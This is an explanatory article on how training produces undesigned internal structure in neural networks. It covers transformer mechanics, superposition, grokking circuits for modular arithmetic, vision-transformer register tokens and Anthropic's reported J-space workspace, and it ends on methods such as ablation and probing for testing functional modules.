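# How training builds working memory in neural networks without anyone designing it

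## How a transformer computes and what its designers specify

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. People write down the form of the function, and a training procedure then sets the weights automatically from examples. Researchers who examine trained networks sometimes find parts with specialised jobs that nobody specified. One candidate is working memory, which in psychology means the temporary store in which a person holds what the current task needs. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, reported something of this kind: a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, which Claude models use in reasoning that never appears in their output. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this set the J-space and reports that it emerged in training, without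 anyone designing or programming it.

Claude and ChatGPT are both transformers, a type of neural network that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes as the dominant architecture for modern assistants. A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a person answering would almost certainly think of it along the way.

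### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is eleven tokens long if each word is one token, as common words usually are. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding depends only on the token, so "webs" starts with the same vector in every sentence.

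From then on the network keeps one vector at each token position and revises it step by step. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that worked out much of the picture given here. The revising is the work of the layers, of which GPT-3, for example, has 96. Each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which many writers call an MLP layer in its own right. Both parts compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h(n) for the residual stream after layer n:

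h′(n) = h(n−1) + Attention(h(n−1))

h(n) = h′(n) + MLP(h′(n))

The vector after any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far. The stream carries information between layers but does no computation itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds the negative. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons clear space by removing what other components had added.

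After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the example prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at the last position, which began as the embedding of "is".

A transformer with no layers would pass that embedding straight to the unembedding. Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Knowing what commonly follows "is" doesn't help it complete a sentence about spiders' legs. The useful information is in earlier positions, and attention heads move it to the last one.

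### Attention heads and the key-value cache

A head computes three short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, by taking their dot product. Softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one:

weight of position j, seen from position i = softmax over j of (query(i) · key(j) / √d)

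where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values according to these weights, passes the average through an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, while values and the output matrix settle what the head carries over. At "is", one head might put most of its weight on "legs" and bring across the fact that the question concerns legs, and another might fetch whatever earlier layers had added at "webs". (This is an illustration of what heads can do; nobody has to assign them these jobs.)

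Information flows only forwards through the text, so producing "8" changes nothing at the eleven earlier positions, including their keys and values. The software that runs the model therefore stores these keys and values for each layer in a key-value cache, and at every new step computes a query, key and value for the new position only. Engineers added the cache to save computation, but it holds the only internal results from earlier positions that later positions can use, and it grows with every token.

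### How "spider" can arise without being written

Attention moves information between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ brings the result back to the original length, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also sets. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of how this formula can retrieve a fact. In the text "Michael Jordan plays", a head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There W₁ responds to the two names occurring together, σ removes weak or spurious responses, and W₂ adds patterns for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". This added information comes from an association stored in the weights, not from the input.

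Applying the same mechanism twice would answer the question about legs. At "webs", heads bring in "animal" and "spins", and an MLP adds a pattern for "spider". Heads at "is" then collect that pattern together with "legs", and an MLP in a later layer adds "eight". A component can use only what earlier components have added, so "spider" has to be present in the residual stream as a pattern of numbers between the two steps, even though the word never appears as a token.

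The architecture does not force the model to take this route, however. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs amounts to a table of token pairs plus a set of rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". Such rules could favour "8" after "is" whenever "webs" and "legs" have occurred, without the model representing a spider at all. A model might well complete a frequently repeated sentence this way, but questions about the animal's eyes or diet would each need separate rules.

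Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which route it takes. *J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small trial on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the shorter prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Applying the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. With this readout, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. A more refined readout, the Jacobian lens, ranked spiders first as early as layers 22 to 24. The order fits the two-step account, but it comes from one prompt, and a pattern that researchers can read may still play no part in producing the answer. Changing the pattern gives stronger evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research paper behind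 Anthropic's announcement, reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

### Directions and superposition

The pattern for "spider" is usually a direction, meaning a particular set of proportions across the whole vector. Researchers occasionally find neurons (single units inside a network) that respond to just one concept, but more often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Beckmann compares a direction to a slider that the heads and MLPs can push up or down. If φ is the direction for "spider", the dot product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present in the vector h, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h strengthens it. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

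Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, has good support because researchers have changed the behaviour of many models by adding or removing single directions. The strong version, that all concepts do, is doubtful, and the survey lists several counterexamples. Even if a direction makes a model more likely to refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

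A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A vector can therefore store more concepts than it has numbers if each concept is assigned one of these nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition, and it works only if few of the concepts are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. The network had to encode five input features in two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, training kept the two most important, gave them perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network learned to represent more features, up to all five, by placing them at other angles.

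Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. If five features are stored as directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, and a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this error. But if the features on either side of a third are active together, their false readings add up to 0.62 and part of the error remains. This seldom happens when features are rare, so the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses to interference. A purely linear network, which lacks the step that sets negatives to zero, never learned to store extra features this way.

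It is not settled how much of this carries over to large language models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues point to later work in which neurons came to respond to unrelated concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so finding a neuron with mixed responses does not prove superposition.

### Circuits

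Directions describe what a network represents at one moment. To explain how it gets from one representation to the next, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The term became common with *Zoom In* (2020), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues on finding meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. A circuit can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or directions and whose arrows show information passing between them. For the spider prompt, the graph might contain the heads that gather "animal" and "spins" at "webs", the MLP that adds "spider", the heads that take it to "is", and the MLP that supplies "eight".

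Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a model's performance on many similar prompts. Others trace how a single prompt leads to a particular answer. Barez and colleagues warn that in either case the resulting graph of components may cover only part of the computation, since other components can contribute to the same answer by other paths.

### What people choose and what gradient descent fills in

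The designers of a transformer choose its architecture, its training data and its loss. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, the number of heads and the formulas above. Designers can vary these, as Meta did when it gave Llama 3 a form of attention in which several queries share one key and value. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are. For next-token prediction, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is "8" and the network gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.90, it is about 0.1.

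Every weight in the matrices for embeddings, queries, keys, values, MLPs and the unembedding starts out as a more or less random number. Gradient descent does the rest. For a batch of text it computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

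Training repeats this process an enormous number of times. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then further adjusts the same weights so that the predictor behaves as an assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude.

No one tells the network to represent spiders. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, so on this one sentence a network that computes "spider" as an intermediate step scores the same as one that memorised a shortcut, provided both give "8" the same probability. Across millions of other sentences their scores may differ greatly, because a "spider" pattern can also help answer questions about eyes, silk and venom. Training could therefore favour reusable intermediate results without anyone having asked for them. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn,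 but not what they learn."

Designers can specify more than this. In a concept bottleneck model, another design covered in the survey, they list the concepts in advance and force the computation to pass through them, so a "spider" unit would exist because they chose to include it. An ordinary transformer has no such list, but its designers do provide a shared channel that every layer can read and add to, and a cache of earlier keys and values. A memory could form in either place, and what the network puts there depends on the weights.

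## What it means for internal structure to be undesigned

Human decisions affect everything inside a trained transformer, because its designers choose its residual stream, heads and loss. A structure is still undesigned, in the narrower sense used here, if training produced it without any architectural part, loss term or label prescribing it. Designers can prescribe a structure by building a component for it, by adding a loss term that rewards the internal pattern itself, or by labelling examples with what the network should represent and training it to match. For example, the "spider" unit in a concept bottleneck model is designed, while a "spider" pattern in an ordinary transformer's residual stream is undesigned, even though the stream itself is designed.

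Whether structure is designed depends on what people specified before training. People can still expect structure they didn't specify if they can work out from those specifications that it will form, and what they can work out changes as knowledge grows. Structure that engineers write into the network is designed. Structure that the training task requires, because no network could do the task without it, is a borderline case. Structure that nobody asked for is undesigned, whether theory led people to expect it or nobody foresaw it.

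### Memory that engineers build in

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has memory as a named part. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and passes its state from each step to the next. Part of that state is a vector called the cell. In the form now in common use, which includes a forget gate that later researchers added, the cell changes at step t as follows:

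c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here g(t) is candidate new content, h(t) is what the rest of the network can read, and the multiplication is number by number. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are vectors of values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous h. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its contents. A forget gate at 0.9 leaves about 35 per cent of a stored value after ten steps, and one at 0.99 leaves about 90 per cent. Training settles when the gates open and what each number in the cell stands for, but keeping, writing and reading are in the formula from the start. (Gating that a network learns without gate units would be a different matter, as would induction heads, which learn to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token.)

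In the Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka described in 2014, the memory is a table of vectors outside the network. To read, the network produces a key, compares it with every row of the table, and averages the rows according to how well they match. To write, it partly erases the rows it has selected and adds new content:

new row = old row × (1 − w × e) + w × a

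where w is the weight on that row, e sets how much to erase and a is the addition. The network can also shift its focus to a neighbouring row and so step through a list in order. All of these operations are matters of degree, which is why gradient descent can train them.

The closest engineered counterpart to the J-space is a network that Anirudh Goyal and colleagues described in 2021. It has several specialist modules and a shared workspace with a few slots. The modules compete through attention to write to the slots, and then all of them read the result. This design follows global workspace theory, according to which a mental content becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. Goyal and colleagues designed the modules, the limited store, the competition and the broadcasting, and left training to determine what the modules would write.

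Engineers can build memory into the residual stream as well. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, replaced the vector at each token position with a matrix M. Their network stores a vector x by pairing it with a key vector q and adding the outer product of the two, which is the grid of every number in q multiplied by every number in x:

M = q₁x₁ᵀ + q₂x₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying M by q₁ gives back exactly x₁ if the keys are perpendicular and of length 1. Otherwise, the result includes some interference. The advantage of this store is that doubling its size adds less than 1 per cent to the number of weights, whereas doubling the residual stream of a comparable standard transformer doubles that number. In the largest comparison, the new design reached the standard model's final training loss with 25 per cent fewer weights and 41 per cent fewer training tokens, though it took slightly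 longer to run.

### Memory that the task demands

Suppose a plain recurrent network, with no memory cell or gates, receives one of eight equally likely symbols, then nothing for nine steps, and must then identify the symbol. The loss depends only on the final answer. If the network's state at the end of the delay is the same whichever symbol it received, it gives the same eight probabilities every time, and its average loss is at least ln 8 (about 2.08), the loss from guessing. A loss near zero therefore proves that the state carried the symbol across the delay.

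It would be misleading to call this network's memory undesigned. Nobody labelled any part of the network as memory, and no loss term includes the network's state, but whoever chose the task made memory necessary for success. "Undesigned" describes the mechanism better, because the task doesn't determine how the network stores the symbol. The network might hold it as a steady pattern or as one that changes in a regular way at every step, and it might use a few units or all of them.

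Predicting the next token is a looser requirement. Many continuations depend on earlier text, but a transformer can read earlier positions through attention, and it can sometimes predict the next token using shortcuts like the one from "webs" and "legs" to "8". Finding a temporary store of intermediate results in a language model is therefore more informative than finding one in a network trained only to remember.

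### What theory led some researchers to expect

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers on its J-space paper. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues from first principles that some kind of working memory ought to exist. Language models can do short chains of reasoning before producing a token, such as working out (3 + 4) × 2. The natural method computes 7 first, which is in neither the input nor the output. The 7 should therefore be in the residual stream, like "spider" in the question about legs, and it should be a direction if that is how the model represents concepts.

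Nanda then explains why the store should be shared. In the Michael Jordan example, which he also uses, the model retrieves "basketball" before the text has shown which fact is needed. Other names lead to "basketball" too, and many later computations might use it. If each source wrote the concept in its own direction, every later computation that used it would have to learn all of those directions, so a single direction per layer is more efficient. Nanda compares this to well-organised software, in which separate parts communicate through a fixed interface.

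No one has to choose the direction that represents a concept. Nanda conjectures that each training example may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction, but that if these directions tend to lean even slightly towards the one that makes the model output the word "basketball", that common component adds up over many examples while the rest cancels out. He expects exceptions when only one circuit ever writes a concept and only one reads it, since those two may use a direction that no other circuit uses.

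Nanda made this argument after seeing Anthropic's results, and an argument is easier to find once the answer is known, though he says he already suspected such a store existed. His argument predicts much less than Anthropic reports. He gives a reason for intermediate results to sit in shared directions, but says the store might lack some of the properties attributed to the J-space. He also finds it surprising that a method based on the model's output scores can locate the store.

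### An unforeseen way to add

The best-understood case of unforeseen structure comes from an earlier study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so 100 + 20 is 7. The main single-layer network was trained on the answers to 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

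At first the network memorised those pairs, so its accuracy on them soon reached 100 per cent while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed success is known as grokking, and it means the network had found some general method.

The method turned out to be trigonometry. The embedding matrix places each number a on a circle, at an angle of w × a, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the point as a sine and a cosine. Its attention heads and MLP then combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum:

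cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Going 113 steps around the circle always makes a whole number of turns, so 120 and 7 land on the same point and the network needs no separate step for the wrap-around. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

One circle can't always separate the right answer clearly from a wrong one. With k = 14, the wrong answer 15 lies only 1/113 of a turn from the right answer 7, so 15 scores 0.998 and 7 scores 1. With k = 35, 15 scores about −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer gets the maximum score on all of them.

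The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Sums of these cosines explain 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The output matrix uses ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each frequency, and the trigonometric formula explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activity along each direction. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

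Nothing in the architecture refers to circles, and the labels are just the correct sums. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller, and grokking did not occur without some such regularisation. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the circular mechanism grew gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising, and that weight decay then removed the memorised answers. People chose to use weight decay, and it affected the outcome, but it favours small weights of any kind and does not specify an algorithm.

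Nanda and colleagues call the periodic patterns surprising, which suggests that they did not expect them, but others might have, since placing the numbers of a clock on a circle is a familiar idea. Networks can also solve the problem in other ways, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention learned modular addition by algorithms that do not use these identities. However, the circles are not unique to one small transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features that combine by the same identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

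For some time, networks seemed to multiply on such a clock differently from how they add, because their weights appeared to use all frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of the analysis. Every nonzero number on a clock with a prime number of positions is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. On a clock of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the weights use only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Anyone who knew the result for addition could have guessed this one, so it would count among the results that theory leads people to expect.

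Once people understand a structure, they can also build it into a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose architecture restricts them to a suitable geometry from the start, which was expected to let them skip the long period of memorising. The circles in such a network are at least partly designed, even if the resulting algorithm is the same one that arose without design in the networks of Nanda and colleagues.

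### Image patches that became storage

Something similar happened in computer vision, involving a structure much closer to memory. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. It usually also has a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Each patch's vector should describe what is in that part of the image, which matters for tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth.

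*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DINOv2, a model Meta trained without labels, about 2 per cent of image patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers tended to lie in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. They became distinct around layer 15 of a 40-layer model, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

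Darcet and colleagues tested what the long vectors contained using probes, simple classifiers trained to read one property from a network's activations. A probe identified a patch's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. A classifier given a single ordinary patch identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for a single outlier. For cars, the figures were 10.8 and 85.2 per cent. The difference was only about three points on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, but outliers did better on all fourteen datasets.

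Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models, with enough training, learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information". A model loses little by reusing a patch of blank sky this way, but its description of that part of the image gets worse. The researchers therefore added a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold the global information instead. Registers correspond to no part of the image, and the model discards them at the end.

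The researchers retrained three kinds of model with registers, one that learned from labels, one from captions and one, DINOv2, from images alone. The outlier patches disappeared from all three. On the aircraft test, a single register carried about as much information as an outlier had before, with 71.1 per cent accuracy against 73.3. DINOv2's score for outlining objects rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its score for discovering objects without supervision rose from 35.3 to 55.4, though the caption-trained model did slightly worse at discovering objects with registers than without. Four registers added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

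The outlier patches closely fit the definition of undesigned structure. The architecture treats all patches alike, and the outliers appear under three different training objectives, none of which includes a term for storage. They aren't inevitable, since DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had none, and Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which features of training produce them. The researchers added the registers deliberately, but only as empty slots. Some registers came to attend to different objects in a scene, although the researchers had done nothing to make them differ.

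The probes can read information from a patch, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, came closer to an answer by finding how the outliers arise. In one version of OpenCLIP, the caption-trained model, the outliers appear after the sixth layer's MLP, and fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of these neurons to chosen patches and set it to zero everywhere else. This let them place the outliers wherever they liked, even in the shape of a heart.

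They could also move the outliers out of the image and into an added token that started as all zeros, without retraining the model. In a DINOv2 model, a probe on this token classified ImageNet pictures with 84.5 per cent accuracy, the same as a probe on the original outliers. A probe on a register that had been part of training reached 83.1 per cent, and one on an ordinary central patch reached 73.3. The model also outlined objects and estimated depth about as well as one with trained registers. Training had already produced the whole mechanism, and it worked with a token that was absent during training.

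When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons instead of moving their effect, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. So the model depends on the outliers, but perhaps not entirely as memory. They report that the outliers have to appear either in a token or as a bias on attention, and they mention earlier work in which very large activations in vision transformers acted as constant biases. If a constant can do part of what the outliers do, that part doesn't involve storing anything about the particular image.

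Registers began as a behavior of certain trained networks but are now an ordinary architectural component, and engineers have since given them a larger role. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images of a scene together, has registers for each image and uses them to exchange information between images. It also keeps the registers for later tasks instead of discarding them.

### Is the J-space undesigned?

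In their commentary on the J-space, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the global workspace in the brain, write that the architecture does not separate a workspace from the rest of the network and that training does not explicitly promote such a separation, yet it appears with training. They contrast this with networks in which researchers imposed a workspace from the start.

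A transformer has no slots like those in the network that Goyal and colleagues built, and its designers did not assign any group of neurons to hold thoughts. But they did provide a residual stream that every later layer can read, so the means of making information widely available is designed. The architecture has no rule that only some of the stream's contents should be put into words or used in flexible reasoning, while the rest serves routine processing.

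The pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the next token. Post-training could more plausibly encourage a workspace indirectly, because a model that has to answer questions about itself might benefit from having its intermediate results in a form it can report. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that the workspace already exists in the base model, before post-training. Post-training changed its contents. For instance, the model began to represent the assistant's reactions to a user's message while reading it.

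We can infer that training produced the J-space because the weights start out random. The vision research has more direct evidence, since Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers appear partway through training. Dehaene and Naccache also say that the workspace emerged "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". This claim about why it arose is harder to establish. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, allow that such abilities might instead "tag along with other helpful capabilities", in which case the structure would still be undesigned.

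The main objection is that none of this should impress anyone, because a network that predicts text well was bound to develop something of the kind. Text is full of implied facts and half-finished inferences, so good prediction takes reasoning in several steps, and reasoning in several steps needs somewhere to keep the results. Nanda, who accepts Anthropic's central finding, puts the conclusion plainly: "we should expect there to be some kind of cognitive space or working memory". (Whether the J-lens finds words merely because researchers build it from the model's outputs is a separate objection, about the instrument.)

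Butlin and his co-authors write that it is "not obvious or predictable" that the patterns the J-lens finds would have the effects they do, and that neither they nor Anthropic's team had expected the results. Anthropic's researchers argue both ways. They say it is not obvious that a language model should have a workspace, since the brain's workspace depends on recurrent activity that a transformer lacks, but they also note that it would be useful to write a result once in a format that many processes can read.

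These disagreements are about how surprising the J-space is. Even if everyone had expected it, that would not show that anyone designed it. People who cross a lawn between two doors wear a path into the grass, and anyone could predict where it will run, though no gardener laid it. Similarly, Nanda's argument relies on what is efficient for a network under a given loss, not on any instruction to build a memory. If he is right, people could expect a shared store from theory, but its finer properties may still be unforeseen.

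People who foresee a structure and act to produce it have designed it, at least in part, as a gardener does by moving a door to get a path in a certain place. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, hoping that the same principles would enter its unspoken reasoning at other times. Afterwards, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space even when nobody interrupted the model. The loss scored only the model's outputs, but the researchers had chosen those outputs for their effect on the J-space, so these particular contents were there by design.

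## How a functional module is defined and tested

A functional module is a part of a network whose removal damages performance on one kind of task much more than on others. A structure that nobody designed may not meet this definition. A module can consist of neurons, attention heads, individual weights or directions in the residual stream, and it doesn't have to sit in one place. Being a module is a matter of degree, because the definition sets no threshold for "much more".

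### Wiring, responses and abilities

"Modular" can mean three things when applied to a network. Structural clustering means that units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Selectivity means that a group of units responds to the same kind of input. Functional specialisation means that one ability depends on a group while other abilities do not, and only this makes the group a functional module. Connections and selectivity don't show whether an ability depends on a group, so researchers test for this by disabling the group and checking whether the network loses that ability but keeps others.

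Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural clustering in networks that classify images. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link between two points. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups in a way that keeps a quantity called the n-cut low:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of links leaving the group ÷ weight of all links attached to its neurons)

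Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside it. For comparison, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and repeated the procedure.

In one experiment, researchers trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits and gradually removed 90 per cent of the weights. The training used dropout, which switches off random units. The networks had an average n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled versions, and each network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, so the effect is reliable. It is also modest, because about 70 per cent of a group's link weight still led outside the group, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

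The result also depended on the kind of network. Six large image classifiers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but small convolutional networks that learned the digits without dropout or other regularisation did not. Clusters also need not correspond to abilities. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout became more clustered than their shuffles, although the data contained no separate skills to learn.

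Even when researchers build the clusters in, the clusters may not specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, connected two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different digit. Each group had to recognise its own digit, but the correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the groups needed to exchange about one bit of information. Every possible connection existed within a group, and a fraction p of the possible connections existed between groups. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then:

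Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q can't exceed 0.5 in this set-up, and it exceeds 0.4 when p is below about 0.11. Even with Q above 0.4, the groups specialised only weakly by three different measures, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Specialisation also depended on the data, and the groups did not specialise when one digit could usually be predicted from the other.

Selectivity is closer to function, but it doesn't show that an ability depends on a group of neurons. For example, *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, into groups and names each group after the texts that activate it most. When the researchers ask for ten groups, one is "Algorithmic Programming", but if they ask for twenty, it splits into narrower groups, such as one for analysing and debugging code.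 The names describe when the neurons are active, and the model might still write programs without those neurons.

### Why one ablation is not enough

Ablation means removing a component or direction to see what the network can no longer do. In this invented example, researchers remove two parts of a network, one at a time, and also a random part of the same size. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score close to zero on both tasks.

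| Part removed | Arithmetic | Naming capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 92 |
| Part A | 35 | 89 |
| Part B | 86 | 41 |
| Random part | 88 | 90 |

Removing part A lowers the arithmetic score by 55 points and the score for naming capitals by only 3. Part A might be a module for arithmetic, or arithmetic might just be the task that any serious damage disrupts first. The random removal can't rule out this second explanation, because it may have missed everything important. Removing part B can rule it out, because that lowers the capitals score by 51 points and the arithmetic score by only 4. If arithmetic were just easier to disrupt, damage that ruins the naming of capitals should have ruined arithmetic too.

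This pattern is a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience, although researchers often rely on selectivity as a proxy. A double dissociation doesn't reveal what the parts compute. Part A might add numbers, or it might only recognise digits, which arithmetic needs and questions about capitals don't. Testing the network on other tasks could separate these possibilities. If A recognises digits, for instance, removing it should also make the network worse at copying a telephone number.

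Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found a double dissociation that illustrates this limit. They trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output units. After training, they froze the weights and searched for the ones that a + b needed. They gave every weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9, and adjusted these probabilities to keep a + b correct while penalising every weight that stayed. This produced a mask, which lists the weights to keep and the weights to set to zero.

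Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask could produce a solution that the full network doesn't use. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the masks, removing only the weights that one addition needed. In an LSTM, removing the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on a + b from 100 to 2 per cent and left accuracy on c + d at 100. Removing the weights for c + d reduced accuracy on c + d to 2 per cent and left accuracy on a + b at 99. The network had learned addition twice, with separable groups of weights for the two sets of inputs and outputs.

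Csordás and colleagues trained another network to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Together, the experiments suggest that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether two tasks need the same operation. The researchers think this may be because routing different inputs to a common module is hard for a network.

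They also found specialised weights in image classifiers. When they removed the weights needed for only one class, accuracy dropped substantially on that class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Finding a module usually takes several methods. One is the probe, which Darcet and colleagues used on image patches. Researchers might use one to find out whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. They run many labelled sentences through the model, record the vector h at a chosen layer and position, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that the following formula matches the labels as well as possible:

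probability of "plural" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Finally, researchers test the probe on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that h contains the information in a form a simple classifier can extract. As a control, they can train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the control probe does equally well, the original probe may be memorising examples instead of extracting something the model represents.

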